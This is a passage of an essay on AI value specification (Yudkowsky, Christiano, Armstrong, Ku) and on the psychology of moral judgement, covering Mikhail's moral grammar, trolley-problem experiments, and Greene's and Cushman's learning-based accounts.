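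Yudkowsky calls the procedure that gets from Fred's brain to his volition the "dynamic". It takes in the state of the brain and other facts, such as where the diamond is, then does "something complicated". Yudkowsky did not specify this procedure, which is the controlling algorithm that Dai would ask for eight years later, but he did describe how it should treat some cases. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. The state of Fred's brain shows that his real motive is hatred of Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

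To reach this verdict, someone has to find a particular belief and a particular motive in Fred's head, but not the part of him that does moral reasoning. The procedure reduces his hatred and lets all of Fred respond.

Yudkowsky expected the results to be uncertain and named three kinds of uncertainty. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might want either of two things depending on chance. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. All three should weaken instructions to do something much faster than they weaken warnings. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is probably a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a reason to fill our lives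 with cheesecake.

The machine would act only where the volitions of many people agree. The strength of a preference would matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm and consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the extrapolation were too chaotic, the machine was supposed to stop visibly and safely.

The researcher Paul Christiano gave a more exact definition that also uses the whole person. His proposal is a form of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying values by reference to what someone would conclude under idealised conditions instead of listing them. *Indirect decision theory* condenses the idea into a formula for the utility U of a possible world w:

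U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into a precise specification. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the specification takes a mathematical model of one human brain and describes an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. U is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The same essay compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which can be defined in one line but is much harder to calculate exactly.

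The definition requires no theory of how reflection works. Even if moral thinking uses every part of the brain, the model doesn't leave any of it out, because it includes the whole brain. Christiano claimed only that his goal was "not terrible". He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling artificial intelligence, and he later listed as a minor concern that it depends on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike real ones.

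Ku considers that concern major. In the discussion of a talk she posted in 2021, a reader said Christiano's theory was less committed to a particular view of what morality is, and asked what hers offered that his didn't. She answered that his method simulates people's biases along with their moral reasoning, so after a few centuries alone, the simulated people might be wiser, stuck in their old blind spots, or slowly going mad. She preferred to understand moral reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that, instead of from "the entire, contradictory kludgy mess of a human brain".

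This sounds like the plan Ku abandoned. Her 2019 method also simulates the mess, as Christiano's does, but evaluates the results differently. Christiano accepts whatever the reflecting person concludes, while Ku compares many possible conclusions and gives more weight to those that the person's own standards produced. This addresses blind spots and madness if she can identify those standards correctly. Otherwise her weights are arbitrary, and Christiano's simpler method, which doesn't need them, looks better.

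### Armstrong's small pieces

The researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are a smaller target than a person and a less ambitious one than a faculty of moral reflection. They are comparisons that people make within their own mental picture of a situation, usually along one dimension. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "that was embarrassing". Armstrong looks for them inside the head because he had helped to prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine what somebody prefers. He discussed the agenda in Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

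Most people have few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so Armstrong would elicit more by asking short hypothetical questions. He wants them short because a long question can create the preference it is supposed to discover. Even a short question can require someone to weigh several partial preferences against each other. An example is whether ten firefighters should have gone into Notre-Dame in Paris during the fire to rescue a relic, at a 10% risk that all of them would die.

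The next step is to extend each preference to cases the person has never considered, weight it by how strongly she holds it, and add up the weighted preferences. Contradictory preferences then often result in a compromise. For example, Armstrong imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays violent games online. Preferences about preferences, such as "I would like to be more generous", raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

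Armstrong reported in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* that simply adding up partial preferences doesn't work. Suppose someone thinks that betraying a friend is worse than stealing, and that stealing is worse than either lying or jumping a queue. Each comparison adds half a point of badness to the worse act and subtracts half a point from the other. Betrayal scores half a point. Stealing loses half a point in the first comparison and gains half in each of the other two, so it also scores half a point. The two come out equally bad because stealing was compared with more acts, even though this person judged betrayal to be worse. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied his procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, to illustrate the agenda and find out where it works and where it fails. Working through the example suggested to him that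 there may be a cleaner way to combine preferences.

Armstrong doesn't separate moral preferences from the rest unless the person does. His procedure removes preferences that depend on false beliefs, but it will still give an evil person an evil utility function. It also leaves little room for moral arguments, because he distrusts long reflection, in which values may drift at random. Nor does he want a person's wish to believe any convincing theory to override the rule about short questions. These limits protect people from manipulation, but they would also exclude much of what Yudkowsky and Ku wanted to preserve, since someone persuaded out of racism or cruelty may have needed a long argument.

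One reader thought that Armstrong couldn't avoid such arguments. This reader valued good conscious experiences, but had no idea how to apply that preference to an arbitrary physical system, because nobody knows how to tell which systems have minds. Humans try to extend a preference like this by doing philosophy, and the reader suggested that we would have to understand how we do that before we could teach it to a machine. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to an earlier stage of his agenda, where he works out what the symbols in a person's head stand for, and he agreed that existing machine learning couldn't do it.

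### Telling a distortion from a value

Ku's method depends on separating changes that follow from a person's standards from changes that merely happen to the person. A reader asked how Ku could tell the difference, since one person's bias may be another's taste. The reader also thought that people's distortions make up much of their individuality, and that without these distortions everybody might end up alike.

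Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. She expects noise, bias and mere association to be examples, but they aren't part of the definition. A criterion isn't a distortion just because the person ends up rejecting it, since it was still a reason, though other reasons overruled it. She also doesn't assume a universal standard. People's criteria probably overlap because people share an evolutionary history, but even two people with the same criterion can reach different results if that criterion takes their present character into account.

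The reply deals with individuality, and the definition isn't circular as long as the program can identify the criteria independently, but that is hard to do. Suppose Anna tends to adopt the values of people she admires. Perhaps this is a weakness that she would be ashamed to learn of. But she may sincerely think that admirable people are good guides to what matters, in which case the tendency is one of her criteria and the program should follow it. Both descriptions might compress her behaviour equally well. Interpreting her charitably may not settle the matter either, because deferring to admirable people can be rational.

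Another reader raised a harder version, in which competition for status can make people want to freeze their moral views and stop reflecting. Ku replied that her theory avoids such influences and follows only correct reasoning. That works for someone whose deeper standards condemn the freezing. But if a zealot's highest standard is loyalty to his present views, Ku's definition would count an argument that changed his mind against that standard as the distortion.

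### The thermostat

Ku looks for a person's values by examining the brain. A reader objected that a system's goals depend on what it is connected to. For example, a simple thermostat contains a metal spring that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. If the switch closes in the cold and controls a heater, the thermostat keeps the room warm. If the same switch controls an air conditioner, it makes a cold room colder. Nobody could tell from the spring alone whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner.

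The reader thought that people were similar. Someone who first met a human with a wire stimulating the brain's pleasure centres might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If that person had instead first met humans in the environment where humans evolved, they might conclude that humans value nourishing food or healthy children, although the brains would be much the same.

Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, the thermostat has no goal for the room, and the person watching it attributes one to it. Humans can refer to outside things because they reason about causes. If crediting someone with the thought "whatever is causing these sensations" explains her behaviour better than crediting her only with thoughts about the sensations, she is thinking about the world.

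Ku also distinguishes what a term refers to from what it means. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals, but they differ in meaning, and would refer to different animals if some had only one of these organs. Ku treats a term's meaning as a rule, contained in the brain, that determines what the term refers to for each way the world could be. Since her program starts with a model of the world as well as the brain, it can use the rule to find what the term actually refers to.

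I think this is a good reply for people, who do reason about causes, and it costs little to admit that thermostats want nothing.

The objector accepted most of it, but asked who the explanation was supposed to be better for. A being like Laplace's demon, which knows the position of every particle, could predict what a woman will do, down to which button she will press, without crediting her with any beliefs or wants. A description in terms of beliefs and wants is shorter, but a being with unlimited computing power doesn't need the shorter description.

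Ku could answer that a description can be shorter and capture a real pattern even if nobody needs it. She holds that a physical state really is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role. The objector would rather tell the demon to model him by his own standards of what counts as a want, but those standards are also in his head, so the demon would have to find them before using them.

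## The view that the mind has a moral faculty with its own rules

June Ku left it to a computer program to find out how people decide what to value. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think researchers can find many of the rules of moral judgement themselves, with the methods linguists use to study grammar. They call this system of rules universal moral grammar and believe people are born with at least its core.

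### From grammar to morality

Native English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to visit?" but don't in "Who do you want to go first?", and very few of them could say why. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition conclude that speakers know a grammar they can't put into words, and reconstruct its rules from speakers' judgments about which sentences are acceptable.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls suggested that a theory of our sense of justice might resemble a theory of grammar. He spent only a few pages on the comparison, but later philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and Susan Dwyer, turned it into a claim about psychology. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008), Hauser, Young and Cushman claim that all humans have a moral faculty that lets them judge actions by their causes and consequences.

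John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, developed this idea in the most detail, in *Universal moral grammar* and then in a 2011 book, *Elements of Moral Cognition*. He had started with the psychologists Sorrentino and Spelke. Their first report together, *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), distinguished the principles that produce a person's judgements from the principles the person cites when asked to defend them. Moral grammarians study the principles that produce judgements, and don't assume that people can find them by introspection, whereas earlier psychologists of moral development, such as Lawrence Kohlberg, had mostly studied the principles people cite.

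### Arguments for a moral grammar

Rawls observed that adults are ready to judge a practically unlimited number of cases, although each adult has met only a few. Martin (2012) explains in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that defenders of moral grammar infer from this that people must have principles in their heads. The ability is good evidence for principles of some kind, but not for specifically moral ones. People can also tell whether any number of unfamiliar chairs would be comfortable, and researchers don't take this as evidence of a mental faculty for chairs.

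Another argument for an innate moral faculty starts from people's inability to explain their moral judgements. In three experiments by Mikhail and colleagues, 125 men and women largely agreed about which acts were permissible but gave widely different reasons, and they consistently failed to state the principles that fitted their own judgements. The University of Pennsylvania Law School slides quote one person's comment on such cases: "It's amazing that I would not throw a person but would throw a switch". Adults can't explicitly teach principles they can't state, so Mikhail and his colleagues proposed that these principles develop from an innate faculty.

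Moral grammarians' third argument is that children know more about morality than their experience could have taught them, so the rest must be innate. Dwyer and Mikhail both point out that very young children treat hitting someone as a different kind of offence from breaking a convention, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school, though adults scold them for both. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that some of the patterns in adult judgements already appear in early childhood, even though the adults who show them aren't aware of any principle behind them. Chomsky had made the same kind of argument about language, and called it the poverty of the stimulus.

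Martin notes that the argument about children depends on the one about adults. If adults don't have a moral grammar, there is nothing for an innate faculty to explain.

### How Mikhail gets from a story to a verdict

The experiments mostly use trolley problems, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the bystander case, a runaway train is heading for five people, and Denise, a passenger, can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, Frank stands above the track beside a heavy man. Frank can save the five only by shoving the man into the train's path.

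A reader learns from such a story who stood where and what somebody could do, but terms like "means" and "side effect" don't appear in it. Mikhail thinks the mind adds them by applying conversion rules, which turn a description of events into a structure that moral rules can work on. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) lists the steps.

The mind first picks out the relevant descriptions of the action and puts the events in the order they happened. Then it works out what caused what. Denise turns the train *by* throwing the switch, and she makes it hit the man *by* turning it. Mikhail draws these relations as an "act tree", adapting an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman.

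The mind next labels effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good. Then it assigns intentions. Nobody has told the reader what Denise wants, so the reader presumes she is aiming at the good effect. The reader therefore treats saving the five as her end, anything she does to bring it about as a means, and bad effects that don't contribute to it as side effects.

Finally, the mind identifies acts, such as homicide and battery, that the law would treat as wrongs unless the agent had a justification. Battery is touching people, or causing something to strike them, without their consent. The consent may be hypothetical. Yanking a man out of the way of a train isn't battery, because he would have agreed to it.

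The Pennsylvania slides give each event a time and a label, which produces these two sequences:

| Order | Denise at the switch | Frank on the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the act | | Touches the man (battery, means) |
| The act | Throws the switch (means) | Throws the man (battery, means) |
| Next | Turns the train (means), which saves the five (end) | Makes the train hit the man (battery, means) |
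| Then | Makes the train hit the man (battery, side effect) | Saves the five (end) |
| After the impact | The man dies (homicide, side effect) | The man dies (homicide, side effect) |

Two rules now settle the verdict. The first prohibits intentional battery, and Mikhail here counts harm the agent knowingly causes as intentional, as well as harm she aims at. Both Denise and Frank break this rule. The second, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise prohibited act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option is available.

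Denise satisfies these conditions. The five are safe as soon as the train turns, so the collision that follows can't be a means of saving them. Frank doesn't satisfy them, since each of his batteries is a step towards saving the five. The verdict on Frank doesn't depend on the killing, because he needs the man's body to stop the train but doesn't need the man to die. The homicide is a side effect in both cases.

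### What people say about the cases

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put these cases on a website that about 5,000 people visited. Of those who saw the relevant case first, 89% judged it permissible for Denise to turn the train, and 11% judged it permissible for Frank to shove the man. The visitors came from 120 countries, though most were from English-speaking ones, and the pattern varied little with sex, age, education or religion. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, a much broader study from 2022, found that people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries all respond to details of this kind, though the evidence was clearer for the use of bodily force than for intention.

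Hauser and colleagues recognised that Denise's and Frank's cases differ in more than whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Frank touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. The researchers therefore wrote two more cases in which the agent only throws a switch. Ned can send the train onto a loop that leads back to the five, but a heavy man on the loop will stop it. On Oscar's loop, a heavy object will stop the train, and a man is standing in front of the object. Hitting the man is therefore a means for Ned and a side effect for Oscar. Of the participants, 56% said that Ned's act was permissible and 72% said that Oscar's was.

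The difference is in the direction Mikhail predicts, and with over 2,600 answers it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But his rules forbid what Ned does, and most people allowed it. The gap is only 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for Denise and Frank. Percentages like these can't strictly be added together, but taken at face value, the distinction between means and side effects accounts for about a fifth of the gap between Denise and Frank. Mikhail could reply that Frank commits three batteries as means and Ned only one. He would then need a rule that makes acts more or less wrong, and the rules above only permit or forbid them.

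### Three principles and how well people can state them

Moral grammarians need to show that people use a principle before asking whether people can state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) did this for three principles in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, using pairs of stories that differed in one respect. The action principle is that causing harm by acting is worse than allowing equal harm by not acting. The intention principle is that harm intended as a means is worse than harm merely foreseen. The contact principle is that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

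The same story could appear in several pairs. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow a boxcar and save five people. The researchers compared Evan with Jeff, who could stop the man from dropping but doesn't, with Frank, who pushes the man by hand, and with Dennis, who pulls a lever to divert the boxcar and drops the man onto the side track as a side effect.

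There were six pairs for each principle. The 332 participants rated every act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was significant in 17 of them. The differences ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points. Among the boxcar stories, pushing the man instead of using a lever made a difference of 1.07 points, about twice the 0.50-point difference between the ratings for Evan and Dennis.

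The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs that they had judged in line with the principles, and asked them to explain the difference. An explanation counted as sufficient if it pointed to a real difference between the stories that could account for the person's answers. 81% of explanations were sufficient for the action principle, 60% for the contact principle and 32% for the intention principle. In 22% of explanations for the intention pairs, participants admitted they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied that the cases differed morally. Some participants claimed to have pressed the wrong button, or assumed facts that weren't in the story. They did this more often for some principles than for others, so the researchers concluded that at least some of these excuses were made up.

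The result for the intention principle fits the comparison with grammar well, especially since a quarter of the participants had studied some moral philosophy. The action principle fits less well, because most people who followed it could say what it was. They may have worked it out only when asked, but they may equally have reasoned from it in the first place. Many participants could also identify physical contact as the difference but were reluctant to say that it mattered morally, whereas English speakers don't usually reject the rules of their own grammar.

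### What the view claims to isolate

Mikhail's rules are a separate description of part of moral judgement. They are more explicit than anything Yudkowsky offered, and others can check them against new cases. But they cover much less, because trolley stories involve strangers, outcomes that are certain and a choice between two acts.

Moral grammarians also claim a separate process. In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman accept a distinction that the philosopher Ron Mallon presses, between rules that merely match people's judgements and rules that people have in their heads. They want their theory to describe the second kind. Their phrase for the faculty, an innate "moral organ", sounds like a separate mechanism, though they would accept an organ with several parts. Mikhail assumes a modular mind too, but he says more about what the faculty computes than about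 where it does so.

Even if Mikhail's rules correctly predicted people's moral verdicts, that wouldn't prove that a separate process produces them. People might reach the same verdicts in some other way, as the patched payroll program did with tax.

### Where morality differs from language

In 2007, the cognitive scientists Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob asked whether moral competence is modular, whether it has a structure like grammar, and whether moral diversity comes from settings that each culture adjusts. They concluded that concepts from formal grammar were of limited use for all three questions.

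Chomsky thought that languages share principles but differ in a few settings, called parameters. For example, English puts the verb before the object, and Japanese puts it after. Hauser suggested that cultures might set moral parameters in a similar way. But people in the same culture disagree about morality, and they change their minds when they hear a good argument, whereas an argument very rarely makes an ungrammatical sentence sound right.

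Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who traces moral judgements to emotions, doubts that there is a critical period in childhood for learning morality, as there seems to be for language. He also doubts that adopting a second morality is like learning a second language. Hauser and colleagues reply that nobody had systematically compared how people learn first and second moral systems, and that linguists could discover the critical period only because they already had a good description of what a mature speaker knows. This is a fair defence, but it also means that some of the most distinctive predictions of the comparison with language had no supporting evidence.

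### Learning without innate moral rules

Prinz thinks that children acquire moral rules through emotional training. Their parents punish them, show anger or withdraw affection, and the children come to feel bad about the acts that led to these reactions. Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, denies that children get too little evidence to learn moral rules. They grow up among stories, gossip, quarrels and games, and adults constantly comment on who did what to whom. Children can pick up patterns from these examples even if nobody states a rule, much as apprentices learn a craft.

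The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues showed how a child might learn the difference between doing and allowing. Suppose a child hears ten scoldings, all for things people did, such as pushing or snatching. If the rule also forbade letting harm happen, and the two kinds of offence came up equally often, the chance that all ten scoldings would be for actions is 1 in 1,024. Even a child with only a rough sense of probability would conclude that the rule covers only actions. She needs to have both possible rules in mind beforehand, but she could form them with an ordinary understanding of causes.

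This explains the action principle better than the intention principle. Children often hear "Did you do it on purpose?", which could teach them to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents. But Dennis knows that the man will die, so he doesn't kill by accident, and a child probably sees few examples that separate harms like his from harms like Evan's. Adults also find the intention principle the hardest to state, so the case for something innate is strongest for that principle.

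*The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (Mahlmann 2023) is one of the most recent full defences of an innate moral faculty. Mahlmann cites findings that infants use normative principles before they can speak. If so, they can't have learned those principles through explicit instruction. But infants also learn a great deal by watching, and an infant who expects people to help each other may have learned to expect this from seeing people help.

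### Judging by feeling

Two of Hauser's co-authors later helped develop a rival explanation. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman suggested in 2010 that people often decide whether an act is wrong by noticing how they feel about it, because wrongness is hard to detect directly. On this account, shoving a man off a bridge seems wrong mainly because the thought of doing it is horrible.

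Moral grammarians answer that the horror also needs explaining. *Our multi system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) reports their point that moral judgement requires computations about agents and their intentions. Someone who sees a man fall from a bridge will be upset whether he slipped or somebody pushed him, but she won't blame anyone until she has worked out which it was. The cases of Ned and Oscar also count against a simple appeal to feeling, because in each case a man throws a switch and the victim dies under a train.

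This reply establishes that people analyse the act before they judge it, but the analysis might still affect the judgement only by causing a feeling. Prinz holds something like this view. He thinks a moral standard is a sentiment, a standing disposition to feel anger, guilt or other emotions about certain acts. Hauser and colleagues respond that a disposition that turns representations of acts into judgements of right and wrong is just what they call the moral faculty. This seems right about what the sentiment does. But Prinz's sentiments come from upbringing and use emotions that people also have outside morality, so his view gives little support to an innate faculty with its own rules. Hauser and colleagues also grant that emotion may influence how people represent a case in the first place, based on evidence from patients with brain damage.

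In the lecture slides *Conclusion* (2025–26), Stephen Butterfill connects each theory with a different puzzle. Judging by feeling would explain why disgust sometimes influences moral verdicts. Mikhail's rules would explain why people's verdicts follow legal principles they have never heard of. Butterfill thinks neither theory fully explains both puzzles.

Mahlmann replies that the findings about disgust concern performance. He thinks a smell in the laboratory may skew a moral judgement without revealing anything about moral competence, just as loud techno music might make people worse at mathematics without revealing how they do it. This is plausible for smells, since few people would cite a smell to defend a moral judgement. Physical contact is harder to classify, because it had some of the largest effects in the 2006 experiment.

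### Whether these are the right rules

Martin thinks that people's judgements show patterns that Mikhail's rules can't explain. A sizeable minority gives the unexpected answer in each trolley case. Men and women answer differently, and people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Mikhail applies double effect by comparing five lives with one, regardless of whose they are, so it would permit Denise to turn the train onto her brother as readily as onto a stranger. Martin concludes that either the moral grammar contains different rules from the ones Mikhail lists, or moral judgement doesn't work like a grammar.

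The finding that judgements vary little by sex doesn't contradict him. Hauser and colleagues tested whether each group found one case more permissible than the other. Men and women can both do so and still differ in how often they permit each act. Mikhail could add a rule about relatives. He could also dismiss some answers as performance errors, since he only has to explain considered judgements, the ones that reflect the underlying competence. Demont objects that the psychologists who build the theory also choose which judgements count as considered. Unless they choose on independent grounds, the theory can't fail. Ned's case is a good test because dismissing the 56% would mean dismissing the majority.

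Demont also questions the presumption of good intentions. He thinks it would make pursuing good an instinct, so that wrongdoers would have defective minds and need treatment rather than punishment. This seems to misread Mikhail, who is describing how an observer interprets someone else's act when there is no evidence of a bad motive. The observer can drop the presumption when such evidence turns up.

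Demont's question about where "ought" comes from is harder. Someone can label a death bad without saying that anyone ought not to cause it. In Mikhail's model, the "ought" enters with legal wrongs such as battery, and Demont asks how a child comes to have those concepts. The definition of battery mentions express, implied and hypothetical consent, and it is hard to imagine what would show that a small child was born with that concept. If the child learned it instead, then an important part of the grammar isn't innate. Mikhail might say that the innate concept is cruder than the lawyer's, perhaps just unwanted harmful contact. But then the precise legal definitions are part of the theorist's description and not necessarily part of the mind.

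### What is left for the faculty

Most of the processing in Mikhail's model happens before any moral rule applies. It involves putting events in order, tracing causes and inferring intentions, which a reader also has to do to follow a detective story. Hauser and colleagues accept this. They say their critics have misunderstood them, and that they never thought representations of actions, causes and intentions were specifically moral. In their view, the moral faculty takes these representations from other parts of the mind and combines them according to its own principles to produce a judgement.

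The faculty would then receive a finished account of who did what and why, and return a verdict. This would make it a separate and fairly small process, like the tax file in the tidy payroll program.

The order of steps in Mikhail's model blurs this boundary. The model labels effects as good or bad before it assigns intentions, and it uses those labels to determine what the agent was aiming at, so some evaluation takes place before the account is finished. Joshua Knobe's case of the company chairman is also awkward for Mikhail, because most people called the harm intentional, whereas the model would class it as a side effect. Mikhail can reply that "intentionally" in everyday speech covers harm that someone knowingly causes.

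The principles may not be specifically moral either. Hauser and colleagues say they don't know whether the action, intention and contact principles belong to the moral faculty or to the systems that supply it. They propose testing whether each principle also influences judgements outside morality, as it should if it belongs to the supplying systems. The action principle seems to do so. Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who each missed the same profit, one by selling the shares that would have earned it and the other by not buying them. Most people expected the one who had acted to feel more regret, although neither had wronged anybody.

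If the other principles are also used outside morality, the faculty might do little more than label results "wrong" or "permissible" after other parts of the mind have worked them out. Mikhail's rules could still describe those results correctly, which would give moral judgement its own description even though it was not a separate process.

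## The view that moral judgement is general-purpose thinking applied to moral questions

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that people have even this reduced kind of moral faculty. He thinks they judge right and wrong with the same mechanisms they use to choose a meal, follow a conversation or plan a journey.

### One job, many mechanisms

*The rise of moral cognition* (Greene, 2014) compares morality to vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than a sailboat, and a sailboat is more like a kite than a motorcycle. Both are vehicles because of what they do, even though sorting machines by their parts would never group them together.

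The category is still real, because it supports predictions. Someone who knows only that an object is a vehicle can expect it to have room for a passenger and some way of steering, but can't tell whether it burns petrol. Similarly, if moral thoughts and feelings serve the same function, we can explain why people have them without knowing how each one works.

Greene thinks the function of morality is to promote and sustain cooperation. Moral feelings do this by rewarding or punishing either the person who has them or somebody else. Guilt punishes the person who feels it, and gratitude rewards another person. Love and contempt are the other two cases, presumably because love makes helping someone rewarding and contempt punishes its target.

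Cooperation may be too narrow an account of what morality is for. Many people think it is wrong to torture a wild animal in secret, though nobody's cooperation is obviously at stake. But Greene's claim about mechanisms doesn't depend on his claim about cooperation. He notes that morality could have some other unifying function and still have no mechanisms of its own.

His evidence is that researchers keep explaining moral judgements by abilities people also use elsewhere, such as learning from experience, representing what others think, imagining distant events, reasoning and resisting impulses. He says these abilities are central to moral evaluation, and don't just support it the way eyesight helps someone read about a dilemma. He admits that some distinctively moral processing could also exist, and that ruling it out would require an exhaustive search of the moral mind.

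### Learning what is valuable

Fiery Cushman, who had worked with Hauser on the trolley experiments, later explained many of the same results as products of general-purpose learning. Cushman (2013) starts with two methods from computer science for using rewards and punishments to decide what to do.

A *model-based* learner builds up a picture of what leads to what, imagines the results of each option, and picks the best. A *model-free* learner doesn't look ahead. For each action in each situation, it stores one number, which reflects how well that action has turned out. After every attempt, it moves the number part of the way towards the latest result:

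new value = old value + a × (result − old value)

In Cushman's example, the learner expects 1.3, gets 2.0, and raises the stored value to 1.5, so *a* is about 0.29. For a model-free learner, reaching a situation that offers a valuable action also counts as a reward. In a maze, the last step before the prize acquires a high value first, then the step before that, and so on back to the entrance. The learner eventually runs the maze efficiently with no record of where the prize is.

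Rats seem to use both methods. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat ignores the lever, as a model-based learner would, but under others it keeps pressing.

Cushman thinks human moral judgement also has these two sources. Looking ahead to the consequences favours sacrificing one person to save five, whether Denise throws a switch or Frank shoves a man off a footbridge. But shoving people has usually gone badly since childhood, when victims cried and adults punished the culprit, so the action has a negative stored value. Throwing a switch has no such history. People can also acquire these values by watching others or being told.

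In one experiment, participants' blood vessels constricted more when they did things like firing a fake gun at someone or hammering a "leg" they knew was a plastic pipe than when they watched somebody else do the same or made similar harmless movements. They expected no injury, so they must have been reacting to the action itself. In other studies, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Their expected distress at seeing a footballer break his leg predicted these judgements weakly or not at all.

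This theory also explains why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. A model-free learner mainly stores values for actions, so letting someone die does not trigger as strong a negative response as killing them.

The intention principle, which distinguishes means from side effects, was the strongest candidate for an innate moral rule. Cushman suggests that people could learn it too, because choosing a subgoal is a kind of internal action and can acquire a stored value. A person making coffee learns that "get milk" is a good subgoal. People could likewise learn that "harm somebody" is a bad one, because it has usually led to distress and punishment. Frank has to adopt "harm somebody" as a subgoal, but Denise only has to adopt "turn the train".

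In *Models of morality* (2013), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett explains the same principle differently, by adding a reflex that makes people shy away from bad prospects, even in their thoughts. When they come to something awful while thinking through a plan, they give less weight to it and to whatever depends on it. Suppose each life counts as 1 and the reflex halves these weights. If the one death is a side effect of saving the five, the plan is worth 5 − 0.5, or 4.5. If the death is the means of saving them, the reflex also halves the benefit, and the plan is worth half of 5 − 1, or 2. Without the reflex, both plans would be worth 4.

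With these numbers, the gap between the two plans grows with the number of people saved. On Cushman's account, the gap need not grow, because the stored value of "harm somebody" doesn't depend on what the harm achieves in a particular case. An experiment that varied the number saved could help decide between the two accounts.

Ayars (2016) raises three problems for Cushman's theory. People learn to dislike many actions that they don't consider wrong, so moral judgement must require more than learned dislike. The theory also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, but there is little evidence that they do. Finally, its explanation of the intention principle relies on unsupported assumptions.

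The first problem matters most for whether moral thinking can be isolated. People who would hate to use a stage knife don't think that actors who use one are doing wrong, so something besides the aversion has to turn "I would hate to do that" into "nobody should do that". Cushman's two methods of learning don't explain this step, and a defender of the moral faculty could say that the faculty performs it.

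### Greene's two processes

In Greene's own explanation of the trolley cases, an automatic process produces an emotional reaction against harming someone up close, while a controlled process of deliberate reasoning favours saving more lives. The two processes conflict in Frank's case, which is why people find it harder than Denise's, where the emotional reaction is weak. Studies of brain activity, brain damage and divided attention provide some support for this account.

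Cushman thinks that "emotion" and "reasoning" are the wrong names for the two processes. Noticing that five is more than one doesn't move anyone to act unless saving five also matters to them, so the controlled process must involve feeling. The automatic reaction depends on details such as whether Frank touches the man or uses him to stop the train, so it must involve some analysis. Cushman instead proposes that one process assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes.

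In *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, Greene (2018) welcomed this change. It makes his theory more general, since both processes also operate in non-moral decisions. But the two processes don't work independently. Imagining outcomes can retrain the stored value of an action, and stored values influence which subgoals and rules come to mind. Anyone trying to extract even one of these general processes would have to account for those links.

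### The poisoned coffee

Suppose Clara stirs white powder into her friend Tom's coffee, and he dies because the powder is poison. In one version, the tin is labelled "sugar" and Clara believes it. In the other, she knows the powder is poison.

In both versions, an observer can tell from ordinary knowledge of causes that Clara put the powder in Tom's cup and that it killed him, and the death is equally bad. The stored value of the bodily action doesn't distinguish the versions either, because spooning white powder into a friend's cup has nearly always gone well. To tell them apart, the observer has to work out what Clara believed. This ability also has many uses outside morality, for example in predicting that Clara will sweeten her own coffee from the tin if she trusts the label, and won't if she knows the powder is poison.

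Once the observer has attributed a belief to Clara, the other mechanisms can use it. If she knew about the poison, she chose to harm Tom, and both her subgoal and the outcome she expected have very negative values. If she trusted the label, she was only trying to sweeten a drink. The observer may then ask whether she should have noticed an odd smell. If so, she might deserve some blame for carelessness.

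In a third version, Clara believes that the powder is poison, but it is sugar, and Tom enjoys his coffee. Most people would still condemn her. Cushman (2015) warns that contrasting "intent" with "outcome" can be confusing. People rarely judge a wish or a misfortune on its own. When we say that somebody intentionally travelled to China, we mean that they made a plan, carried it out, and got there as a result. Clara made a plan to poison Tom and carried it out, so people are judging her action as well as her intention, even though the plan failed. They would have much less to condemn if she had wished him dead while stirring in what she knew was sugar.

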